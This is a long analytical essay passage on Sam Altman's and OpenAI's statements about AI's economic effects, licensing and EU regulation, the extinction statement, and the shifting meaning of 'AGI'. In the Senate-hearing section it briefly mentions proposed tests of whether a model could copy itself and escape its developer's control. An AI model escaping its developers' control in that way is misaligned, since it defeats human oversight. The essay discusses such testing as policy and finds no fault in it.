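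Altman's "American Equity Fund" would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies every year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, paid in dollars. It would distribute both to every adult citizen. Altman assumed that companies and land would double in value over ten years and that the tax would reduce those values by 15%.

| | Companies | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
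| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After the 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion |
| Payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 |

The total is $13,600, which Altman gave as about $13,500. Well over half would arrive as shares. The total is a little less than the $15,000 basic income whose cost he had worked out in 2014, but he expected falling prices to let people buy much more with it.

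Altman wrote that adults would receive this much even if AI did not speed up growth. But he also suggested phasing the tax in, with the full 2.5% applying only after GDP had grown by 50%. The American economy took the 13 years to 2019 to grow that much. At that pace the tax would still be below its full rate after ten years, so under the phase-in the payment does depend on faster growth.

The plan would have taken wealth from shareholders and landowners, so it was an odd way to appeal to investors. But proposing it carried little risk, since no legislature was considering it and most of the cost would come after a boom. Altman called the technological revolution "unstoppable", which implied that voters could decide how to share the proceeds but not whether to go ahead. Five years later, Altman was saying that nobody knew what to do about AI's effect on the balance between labor and capital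 (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, 2026).

### The argument for gradual release

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* why it was releasing such systems to the public even though it thought their successors might be catastrophic. The company wrote that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential".

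Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI thought that planning without experience would work badly. It argued that releasing weak systems would let a developer find out what goes wrong while mistakes do limited harm, and would give governments and the public time to adapt the economy and write rules. If a developer instead kept its work secret until it had built AGI, the world might have only one chance to get everything right.

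This works only if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and if releases don't push competitors to move faster. The second condition was already doubtful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told senators in May that competition with Microsoft and OpenAI had forced Google's parent company to rush out products and put less emphasis on safety. OpenAI had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the developments that might make it change its plans, but did not say how it would recognise such a race.

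Gradual release also lets a company earn money from its product. As with the Charter's commitment to technical leadership, OpenAI had a safety reason for doing what a commercially ambitious company would have done anyway. That doesn't make the reason wrong, but releasing ChatGPT is poor evidence that OpenAI believed it.

Other parts of the plan would have restricted OpenAI more. The company supported independent audits before new releases and said governments should know about the largest training runs. It also said the most advanced developers might eventually need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and might have to slow down together at critical moments. It gave no dates or thresholds for these measures, though it promised to say more about audits later that year.

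### Licences, inspectors and extinction

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He would set tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He would also require audits by outside experts. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job.

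Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold that officials could adjust as methods improved. He preferred a test based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to develop, and not for what existing models could do. The proposal therefore exempted all current products, including OpenAI's.

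Altman was less alarming about jobs than he had been in 2021. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as good at "tasks, not jobs", and said that although it would automate some jobs entirely, the jobs of the future would be better. This was partly because he was describing an existing model to the senators, whereas his essay had described a distant future. He agreed that very powerful systems would affect jobs differently, but he did not repeat his warning that most people could end up worse off.

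Altman was also vague about the larger danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 line about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had not answered the question. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

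Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other witness, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) found experts divided over Altman's proposal, and Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described the proposal as not "ready for prime time". Blumenthal was delighted and told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

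Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea to the whole world in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI systems could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers used their systems. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily first, and individual countries could then require it. Developers might also agree to limit how much AI could improve each year.

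The three men wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold. They said existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and warned that strict rules for existing systems would distract from the danger from systems above the threshold.

They also explained why they did not propose a halt. The benefits would be huge, they wrote, the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and more groups were trying, so preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime". Yet their inspectors would also have to monitor computing power and energy use around the world. If that monitoring could enforce a speed limit, it is hard to see why it could not enforce a temporary halt. They could reply that developers have less reason to cheat on a speed limit, because it still lets them build the technology. But falling costs would weaken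 a speed limit too, since projects that inspectors could once spot by their size would become small enough to hide.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Microsoft executives, but no leaders from Meta. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed.

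The statement named no policy, so an executive could sign it without accepting any particular rule. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about remedies could sign it together. Their signatures were useful evidence of concern but committed them to almost nothing.

### What OpenAI asked of Europe

Altman spent a month touring capitals and calling for global regulation. Then, in June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that the company had been trying to soften the European Union's AI Act. European Commission documents that Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests showed that OpenAI had set out its main demands in 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and kept meeting officials in 2023.

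Under the draft Act, developers of "high risk" systems would face strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Legislators were considering whether to put general-purpose systems in that category. Three OpenAI employees told Commission officials in June 2022 that they were worried about this. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, even though people could put it to high-risk uses.

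In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed AI as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It thought a separate duty to label AI content was enough. It also wanted developers to be able to make safety updates to their systems without a long official assessment first. In education and employment, it asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or drafting exam questions that a person would then check.

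OpenAI got much of this in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. The Parliament did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it left out the amendment about human-like content. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The most powerful general models would be a separate category, and their developers would have a shorter list of duties: assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing their use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it supported the separate category.

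The Parliament's text was a negotiating position, and the EU adopted the final law in 2024. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content, according to the online guide *EU AI Act*. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. This threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ operations that the Commission later used to help identify general-purpose models, as Technology's Legal Edge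 explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

OpenAI therefore avoided the blanket high-risk label. The EU did adopt a computing threshold close to the one Altman had described to Ossoff, but without requiring a licence. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

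It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced any of this. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that apply AI to risky tasks rather than on those that build general-purpose models. The American government took a similar position. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), it warned in October 2022 that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's popularity then surprised European legislators. This gave them reasons of their own to reconsider the draft.

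OpenAI could oppose one draft law and support other rules without hypocrisy, and it wanted light treatment for existing systems in both Brussels and Washington. It is harder to reconcile what it offered each side in exchange. A Commission source told Perrigo that in the June 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like", and Leufer complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but objected to making them a legal minimum. In May 2023, Altman asked senators to require licences and also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

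### Were the warnings marketing?

Critics have accused AI executives of talking about catastrophe to advertise their products and to obtain rules that would burden smaller rivals. The two accusations require different evidence.

The warnings were advertising only if they made the technology look more powerful, somebody rewarded the companies for that, and the executives issued them for that reason. The first condition is plausible. A machine that could end civilisation could presumably also do commercially useful work, and OpenAI regularly mentioned the dangers and the riches together, as in its February essay, which referred to "boundless downside and boundless upside".

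There is some evidence that the warnings and calls for regulation were rewarded, but mostly by politicians. At the Senate hearing, a senator asked Altman whether he could run the proposed regulator, and the chairman later praised him. It is harder to show that customers or investors responded to the warnings. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but ChatGPT's success and OpenAI's research are enough to explain that. Altman testified that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the case that he wanted money for himself, though he still had a company to fund and a reputation to gain.

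Altman had already warned of the danger and called for a government agency in his 2015 posts. This is strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots, but it does not show why he chose to speak when he did. An executive can time a sincere warning for effect, as Altman had considered doing with his letter on regulation.

Independent scientists with no chatbot to promote also signed the extinction statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google; Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal; and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Their signatures reveal little about Altman's motives, though, since he could have been right about the risk and still have found it useful to mention. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, did not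 sign. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away models that a licensing system might have restricted, so his employer had an interest in the question too.

The charge about smaller rivals starts from a sound premise, that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. If getting a licence cost $20 million, a developer spending $2 billion a year would lose 1% of its budget, while one spending $50 million would lose 40%. Altman told the senators that rules OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company. Marcus called this danger regulatory capture but still supported licensing.

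Altman answered by pointing to the threshold, saying the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. This protects a small developer only while it stays small. A start-up that tried to match OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor, and if the cost of building powerful AI kept falling, a fixed threshold would eventually catch open-source projects too. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier had some benefits because there would be fewer to watch, though he added that consumers needed a choice. The exemption is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI wanted to crush small developers, but a weaker reply to the claim that licences would protect the leaders from new challengers.

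The best evidence about what OpenAI wanted is its conduct in Europe, where it fought the proposal to treat every general-purpose system as high risk. The largest companies could most easily have afforded to comply, so the proposal would have suited OpenAI well if it had been trying to load costs onto smaller rivals.

The European documents fit a simpler account, in which OpenAI wanted few obligations on the products it was selling and would accept strict ones on systems that nobody had built. Someone who sincerely believed that the danger lay in future systems would take the same position, and so would someone who wanted credit for supporting regulation without being burdened by it. The two would take different positions only when more powerful models arrived and the rules became a burden. When Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, he opposed requiring government approval before a model's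 release.

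## The claim that AGI will change surprisingly little, 2024 to 2025

In January 2024, eight months after asking senators to license the most powerful AI systems, Sam Altman said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI might arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future". According to CNBC Africa, he added that it "will change the world much less than we all think" and that the same was true of jobs.

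For the next two years Altman kept saying that AGI would disrupt daily life and society much less than people expected. He usually predicted enormous change on the same occasion. Whether the claim was wrong or self-serving depends a good deal on what he meant by "less".

### What Altman said, and to whom

Altman spoke about the subject twice at Davos, a meeting of executives, investors and officials. He made the remark about jobs in one conversation. The other was with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and was their first joint public appearance since Altman's brief dismissal two months earlier. Altman said that when AGI came, "the world will freak out for two weeks" and people would then go back to doing human things. VentureBeat found him much less prophetic than in February 2023, when OpenAI had written of "grievous harm" and of "turbocharging the global economy". Altman explained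 his calm in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) by saying that people had gained better tools before and were "still very focused on each other".

In late 2024, shortly after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, Altman made the claim on 20VC, a podcast about start-ups and investing. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reported his prediction that within five years people would remark that "the AGI moment came and went", and society would have changed "surprisingly little". He compared this to the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a person. He thought computers had passed it and life had carried on. In the same answer he predicted an "unbelievably rapid rate of improvement" in technology and a stream of discoveries across the sciences.

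In an interview at the DealBook Summit, a business conference in New York, on 4 December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less" (The New York Times, 2024). He said the world would go on "in mostly the same way", with faster growth, and that economic disruption would take a while because society has a lot of inertia. Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, also quoted Altman's next remark, that not much might change in the first couple of years, "And then maybe a lot changes." The International Business Times reported the same interview under an almost opposite headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts Superintelligence Will Threaten Jobs*, because Altman had also warned of an "intense" long-term impact.

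A month later he said on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast, "Eventually, I think the whole economy transforms" (Fortune, 2025). He thought people would find new jobs, as they always had.

Altman wrote *Three Observations*, a post on the economics of AI that he published on his blog in February 2025, for the general public. He observed that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same improvement. He also observed that the price of any given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and he argued that each further step in intelligence is worth far more than the last. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

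Later in the post he wrote that life would "go on mostly the same in the short run", and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024, still falling in love, arguing online and going hiking. But he based the case for investment on the next ten years, writing that "the long-term changes to our society and economy will be huge" and that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everybody alive in 2025 put together.

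Altman made the fullest statement of this claim in June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he also wrote that "the takeoff has started". A singularity is a point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do useful work in the physical world in 2027. After that, robots could build more robots, along with the factories and data centres that AI needs. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. He wrote that in "the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", since people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other very important ways the decade would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". He expected living through it to feel "impressive but manageable".

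In October 2025 Sam Altman talked to two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the transcript, a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he predicts that AGI will "go whooshing by" and bring less than "the impossible amount" of change people imagine. One of the partners, Ben Horowitz, added that it wouldn't be the singularity, and Altman agreed. Four months earlier, Altman had published an essay with that word in its title. He had changed his mind again by July 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

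In the same interview Altman said he was making a very aggressive bet on infrastructure and that he would not spend on that scale if today's models were all OpenAI would ever have. Asked how far it could grow, he said there was a limit somewhere, because there is only so much global GDP. He also expected "some really strange or scary moments".

### Four meanings of "little change"

These statements sound alike, but they make at least four different claims.

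- **Slow at first.** AGI arrives and a few years pass before much happens. This is compatible with any amount of change later.
- **Little felt.** A great deal changes, but people get used to each step and don't experience it as a rupture.
- **Little in what matters most.** Work, wealth and science may be transformed, while love, friendship and play survive.
- **Little overall.** Even after decades, AGI turns out to have been a modest development.

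| Occasion | Main audience | Meaning it supports | Large change he predicted at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2024 | Executives, investors, officials | Little felt; little in what matters most; possibly little overall | Everyone gains much greater abilities |
| 20VC, late 2024 | Founders and investors | Little felt | Very rapid progress in AI and the rest of science |
| DealBook, December 2024 | Business leaders | Slow at first | Perhaps "a lot" after the first couple of years |
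| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | General readers | Slow at first | Huge changes to society and the economy |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | General readers | Little felt; little in what matters most | Superintelligence, self-building robots, the loss of whole classes of jobs |
| a16z, October 2025 | Founders and investors | Little felt | Important scientific discoveries by AI within two years |

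Only Altman's Davos remark comes close to saying that AGI will change little overall, and even there he was comparing the change with what people expected. If people expect AI to transform 90% of jobs and it transforms 50%, the change will be much smaller than expected but still one of the largest in the history of work.

The claim's different meanings call for different policies. Governments can leave AGI alone if it changes little overall, but if it changes little for two years and then a lot, they should use those two years to write the rules and fix the safety net. Someone who heard only "it will matter much less" at DealBook could easily have drawn the wrong lesson, even though the phrase accurately summarized what Altman believed.

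### The argument, premise by premise

Altman never set out the case for the small-change claim in one place. Put together from the interviews and essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. People adapt quickly. A new ability amazes them for a week or two, and then they take it for granted.
2. Institutions move slowly. Companies, governments and professions take years to reorganise around a new technology.
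3. Progress comes in steps. Each model is somewhat better than the last, so there is no single day on which everything changes.
4. Daily life keeps its core. People care about other people, and "we don't care very much about machines".

So AGI, when it arrives, will feel like much less of an event than its name suggests.

The premise that people adapt quickly has the most evidence behind it. By October 2025 about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and few of them still seemed to find it miraculous. But the Turing test is a poor guide to AGI, because passing it only requires holding a conversation, which is not enough to do a person's job. People could get used to a system that can do most jobs and still be unable to compete with it for wages.

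The claim that people adapt quickly is also in some tension with the claim that institutions change slowly, since institutions consist of people. Altman can reasonably reply that people get over their surprise in two weeks, while redesigning a hospital or a tax office takes years. But then quick adaptation mostly explains why people would stop noticing AI, and gives no assurance that schools, courts and welfare systems would be ready in time.

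Institutions are slow to change, which is a good reason to expect a slow start. But that delay limits change only while AI has to enter the economy through existing organisations. Altman himself described robots that could run an entire supply chain, from mining to manufacturing. A company that started with such machines would not need to persuade an established workforce to change its habits, and slower competitors might close.

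The premise about steps conflates smooth change with slow change. Something that doubles every year grows smoothly, but is about a thousand times bigger after ten years. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He also wrote that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and that progress would obviously be quite different if a decade's research fitted into a year or a month. Smooth progress over the past few years therefore doesn't show how long the steps will stay small.

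The claim that the core of daily life will stay the same is probably true and almost impossible to refute. People kept loving their families through the industrial revolution and both world wars.

The argument reasonably supports the idea that AGI's effects will start slowly, as well as Altman's view that people will get used to a lot. It doesn't support the idea that AGI will change little overall, but Altman usually didn't claim that.

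### Moving the upheaval to another word

The claim depends partly on what Altman meant by AGI. At DealBook he said there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence", and that many of the safety concerns he and others had raised did not apply to the moment AGI arrived. Heath argued that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. If superintelligence is defined as the stage that brings the upheaval, then it is true by definition that AGI will change little.

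OpenAI's definitions of AGI became less demanding. The Charter required AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet the second definition and still be worse than people at most paid work. In January 2025, before *Three Observations* appeared, Altman had said OpenAI's next goal was "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*.

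By December 2025 Altman was suggesting that AGI might already have arrived. "AGI kinda went whooshing by," he said on the Big Technology podcast, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said it hadn't changed the world much, "or it will in the long term", but "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He suggested that superintelligence could mean a system that does a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even one with AI's help. The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* reported his complaint in the same interview that the term AGI was "very under-defined". Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, wrote that Google's latest model had put OpenAI on emergency footing and that people were worrying about the cost of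 its data centres. A company in that position gains something by saying that it has already built AGI and has a larger goal ahead.

In Altman's defence, he was partly restating an old distinction at DealBook. OpenAI had attached its gravest warnings to superintelligence well before it needed to play down AGI. The February 2023 post warned about "a misaligned superintelligent AGI", and the proposal for international inspectors that May was entirely about superintelligence. Systems had also improved unevenly, with superhuman results at some tasks and silly failures at others, which made a single threshold for AGI look less sensible than it had in 2018. Other people were also saying that AGI had arrived. The investor Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that this had happened about three months earlier, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*.

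Nobody can test a forecast about AGI's effects if the forecaster can decide afterwards which system counted as AGI. Under the 2018 definition, the claim that AGI would change little was a bold prediction about machines that could do most jobs, but by the end of 2025 it had become an observation that ChatGPT had not yet transformed society.

### What the word was worth in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to care what AGI meant. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

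At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist, told Altman and Nadella that a declaration of AGI would throw their commercial relationship "out the window". Altman answered that it would be a moment for the board to reconsider, and that he hoped to keep selling products. Nadella seemed unworried. But Fortune (2025) later reported that the AGI clause in the companies' contract had caused tension, because Microsoft feared a premature declaration and OpenAI's power to make one looked like leverage.

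A modest idea of AGI would have made that leverage more credible. If the public expected AGI to arrive almost unnoticed, a board could more easily defend announcing it on the strength of an improved chatbot, which would look ridiculous if people expected something spectacular. Heath called the clause an "escape hatch" that depended on AGI, not superintelligence, and reported hearing that OpenAI planned to combine its language models and declare the result to be AGI.

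Later that month The Information reported a detail that weakens this explanation. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes its account of a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explained that the systems would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. Calling a chatbot AGI at a conference would not have come close to meeting those terms. The terms did leave some room for argument, because a system can be able to generate $100 billion before it has earned any of it.

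Altman added a footnote to *Three Observations* saying that his use of "AGI" did not alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and that he expected the partnership to last. He called the footnote "silly" and blamed journalists for making it necessary.

The companies then dismantled the clause in two stages. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI said it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft took a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison read this as the end of the clause.

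Altman kept claiming that AGI would change surprisingly little after OpenAI lost the power to declare AGI alone, which suggests that the contract was not his main motive. He made one of his plainest statements of the claim, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", two months after that loss. He had also made the claim at Davos, long before the 2025 renegotiation. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to stay flexible about what counted as AGI, and it may have encouraged Altman to say that AGI was close, but it explains much less about why he kept saying that people would be fine.

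### Reassurance and its critics

The longest reply to *The Gentle Singularity* was *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He thanked Altman for publishing his views and then went through the essay passage by passage.

He thought Altman had set an absurdly low bar, and said Altman was essentially predicting that people in the 2030s would be alive. People in 1000 BCE also loved their families and played games, so a decade that was "not wildly different" in those respects could differ from the present as much as the present differs from the Bronze Age.

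Mowshowitz also didn't accept the calm so far as evidence of how little AGI would change. Altman had written that the world was much less weird than it should be with superintelligence so close. Mowshowitz replied that the world would become strange when superintelligence was built, not when it was merely close. He also doubted that people had adapted to existing AI, saying that most, including himself to some extent, had found a few easy uses and were ignoring the rest.

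Mowshowitz's main objection is that if AI can do anything a person can do, people can't adapt by finding new work, because AI can do the new jobs too. People found new work after earlier inventions because those inventions were tools that somebody had to use. He used chess as an example. For a short time after computers overtook the best players, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. He expected the same sequence in many kinds of work. Altman's answer, that people will go on wanting things from other people, covers some jobs, such as playing chess for an audience, but Altman gave no reason to think it would cover enough of them.

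Altman's plan for the dangers was first to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz objected that Altman offered no method for the first step and that the second conflicts with it. If everyone directs a superintelligence as they please, the systems will not all act on what people collectively want. Altman left society to decide how to balance user freedom against "broad bounds".

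Altman had also become vaguer about economics. In 2021 he had proposed a specific tax and payment, but in *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote only that a much richer world could "seriously entertain new policy ideas we never could before". Mowshowitz, though not inclined to be generous, thought Altman had one decent excuse, which was that anyone who names a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable invites attack and gains nothing.

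Altman ended the essay by hoping that humanity would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Mowshowitz read that line and much else in the essay as telling readers that there was nothing to see and that nobody should regulate OpenAI. A more cynical version of the theory is that the talk of limitless wealth was meant for investors, and the assurance that life would go on as normal was meant for politicians and the public.

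Altman's views on regulation fit this theory fairly well. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but in October 2025 he told a16z that most regulation "probably has a lot of downside", and that only "extremely superhuman" models deserved careful safety testing. If AGI will change surprisingly little, regulation can wait for superintelligence. However, he also wanted the rules to apply to future systems in 2023, when his tone was much more alarming, so his position on current products had not changed.

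Altman's choice of audiences fits less well with the idea that he was trying to avoid regulation. He made his most reassuring remarks to investors and business leaders, who were not the people most likely to regulate him, although he knew that reporters would spread what he said. He also put alarming predictions in the same public texts as the comforting ones. He wrote on his blog that the takeoff had started and that whole classes of jobs would go, which an executive trying to keep politicians from worrying would have done better to leave out.

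James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer who favours rapid technological progress, read the essay more sympathetically in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. He called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but took the essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. He thought Altman was responding to a recent warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could push unemployment to 20%, and to a Pew survey which found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts. Altman could make radical change easier to accept by making it sound gradual.

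This convincingly explains the essay's timing, but it can't explain where the claim came from, because Altman had been making it since Davos, well over a year before Amodei's warning.

Pethokoukis was sympathetic to the essay's claim that the change would be gentle, since important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity, but he doubted it would come so soon. He saw no sign in economic data, business adoption or financial markets that a transformation was imminent, and thought the only evidence for one was what chief executives said and how much money was going into the industry. Mowshowitz found the rapid timeline believable but could not see how such rapid change would be gentle. These objections were a problem for Altman, who needed superintelligence to be close enough to justify OpenAI's spending and mild enough not to frighten anyone.

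### Slow diffusion without a product to sell

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists with no frontier model to promote, made the best case for gradual change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and expected AI to be transformative over decades.

They distinguish three things that usually get lumped together: methods, such as a more capable model; applications, the products that companies build with those methods; and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve in months. Applications take longer, because a developer has to make them reliable in a particular setting. Adoption is slowest, because it requires training, new procedures, new contracts and sometimes new laws.

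Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they had redesigned their factories around small motors at each machine and retrained their workers, a process that took around 40 years. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked good in development but then missed two-thirds of cases.

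They have interests too, since both had built reputations on debunking exaggerated claims about AI and had written a book doing so. But their interests conflict with those of a company that needs enormous investment, so their agreement with Altman about a slow start is stronger evidence than another executive's agreement would be.

The agreement is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the slowness to last because it depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Altman expected a short delay, followed by self-building robots and scientific progress at ten or a hundred times the usual rate. They also doubted that superintelligence was a useful idea, while Altman was trying to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, which they thought would help whether or not their forecast was right.

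Their case is weakest where AI can do the work of adoption. If a system can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and draft its new procedures, the 40 years that factories needed may be a poor guide to how long AI will take. Regulators and customers would still have to decide for themselves whether to trust the result, but plenty of work is unregulated, and customers who want the lowest price may not ask whether AI did it.

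### The claim against the evidence of 2026

Altman's predictions about AI in research held up well. In June 2025 he said that 2026 would probably bring systems that could produce novel insights. In October he called AI that can do science his own equivalent of the Turing test and "a real change to the world", and said he expected important discoveries within two years.

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, with versions for the proof-checking program Lean, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Roughly, VP ≠ VNP means that there is no efficient formula for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. The question had been open since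 the late 1970s. AI was also doing more of the work of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

Meanwhile, American productivity growth looked fairly ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

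An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that certain tasks take up 5% of all working hours, and that AI halves the labour they need. The same output then requires 2.5% fewer hours, so output per hour rises by about 2.6%. If only a quarter of that work changes in the first year, the gain that year is about 0.6%, which is easy to miss among other changes in productivity. Even if the tasks came to need no labour at all, the total gain would be a one-time 5.3%, because the other 95% of the work would take as long as before. Economy-wide growth therefore depends much more on how much of the work AI takes over than on how well it does any one part.

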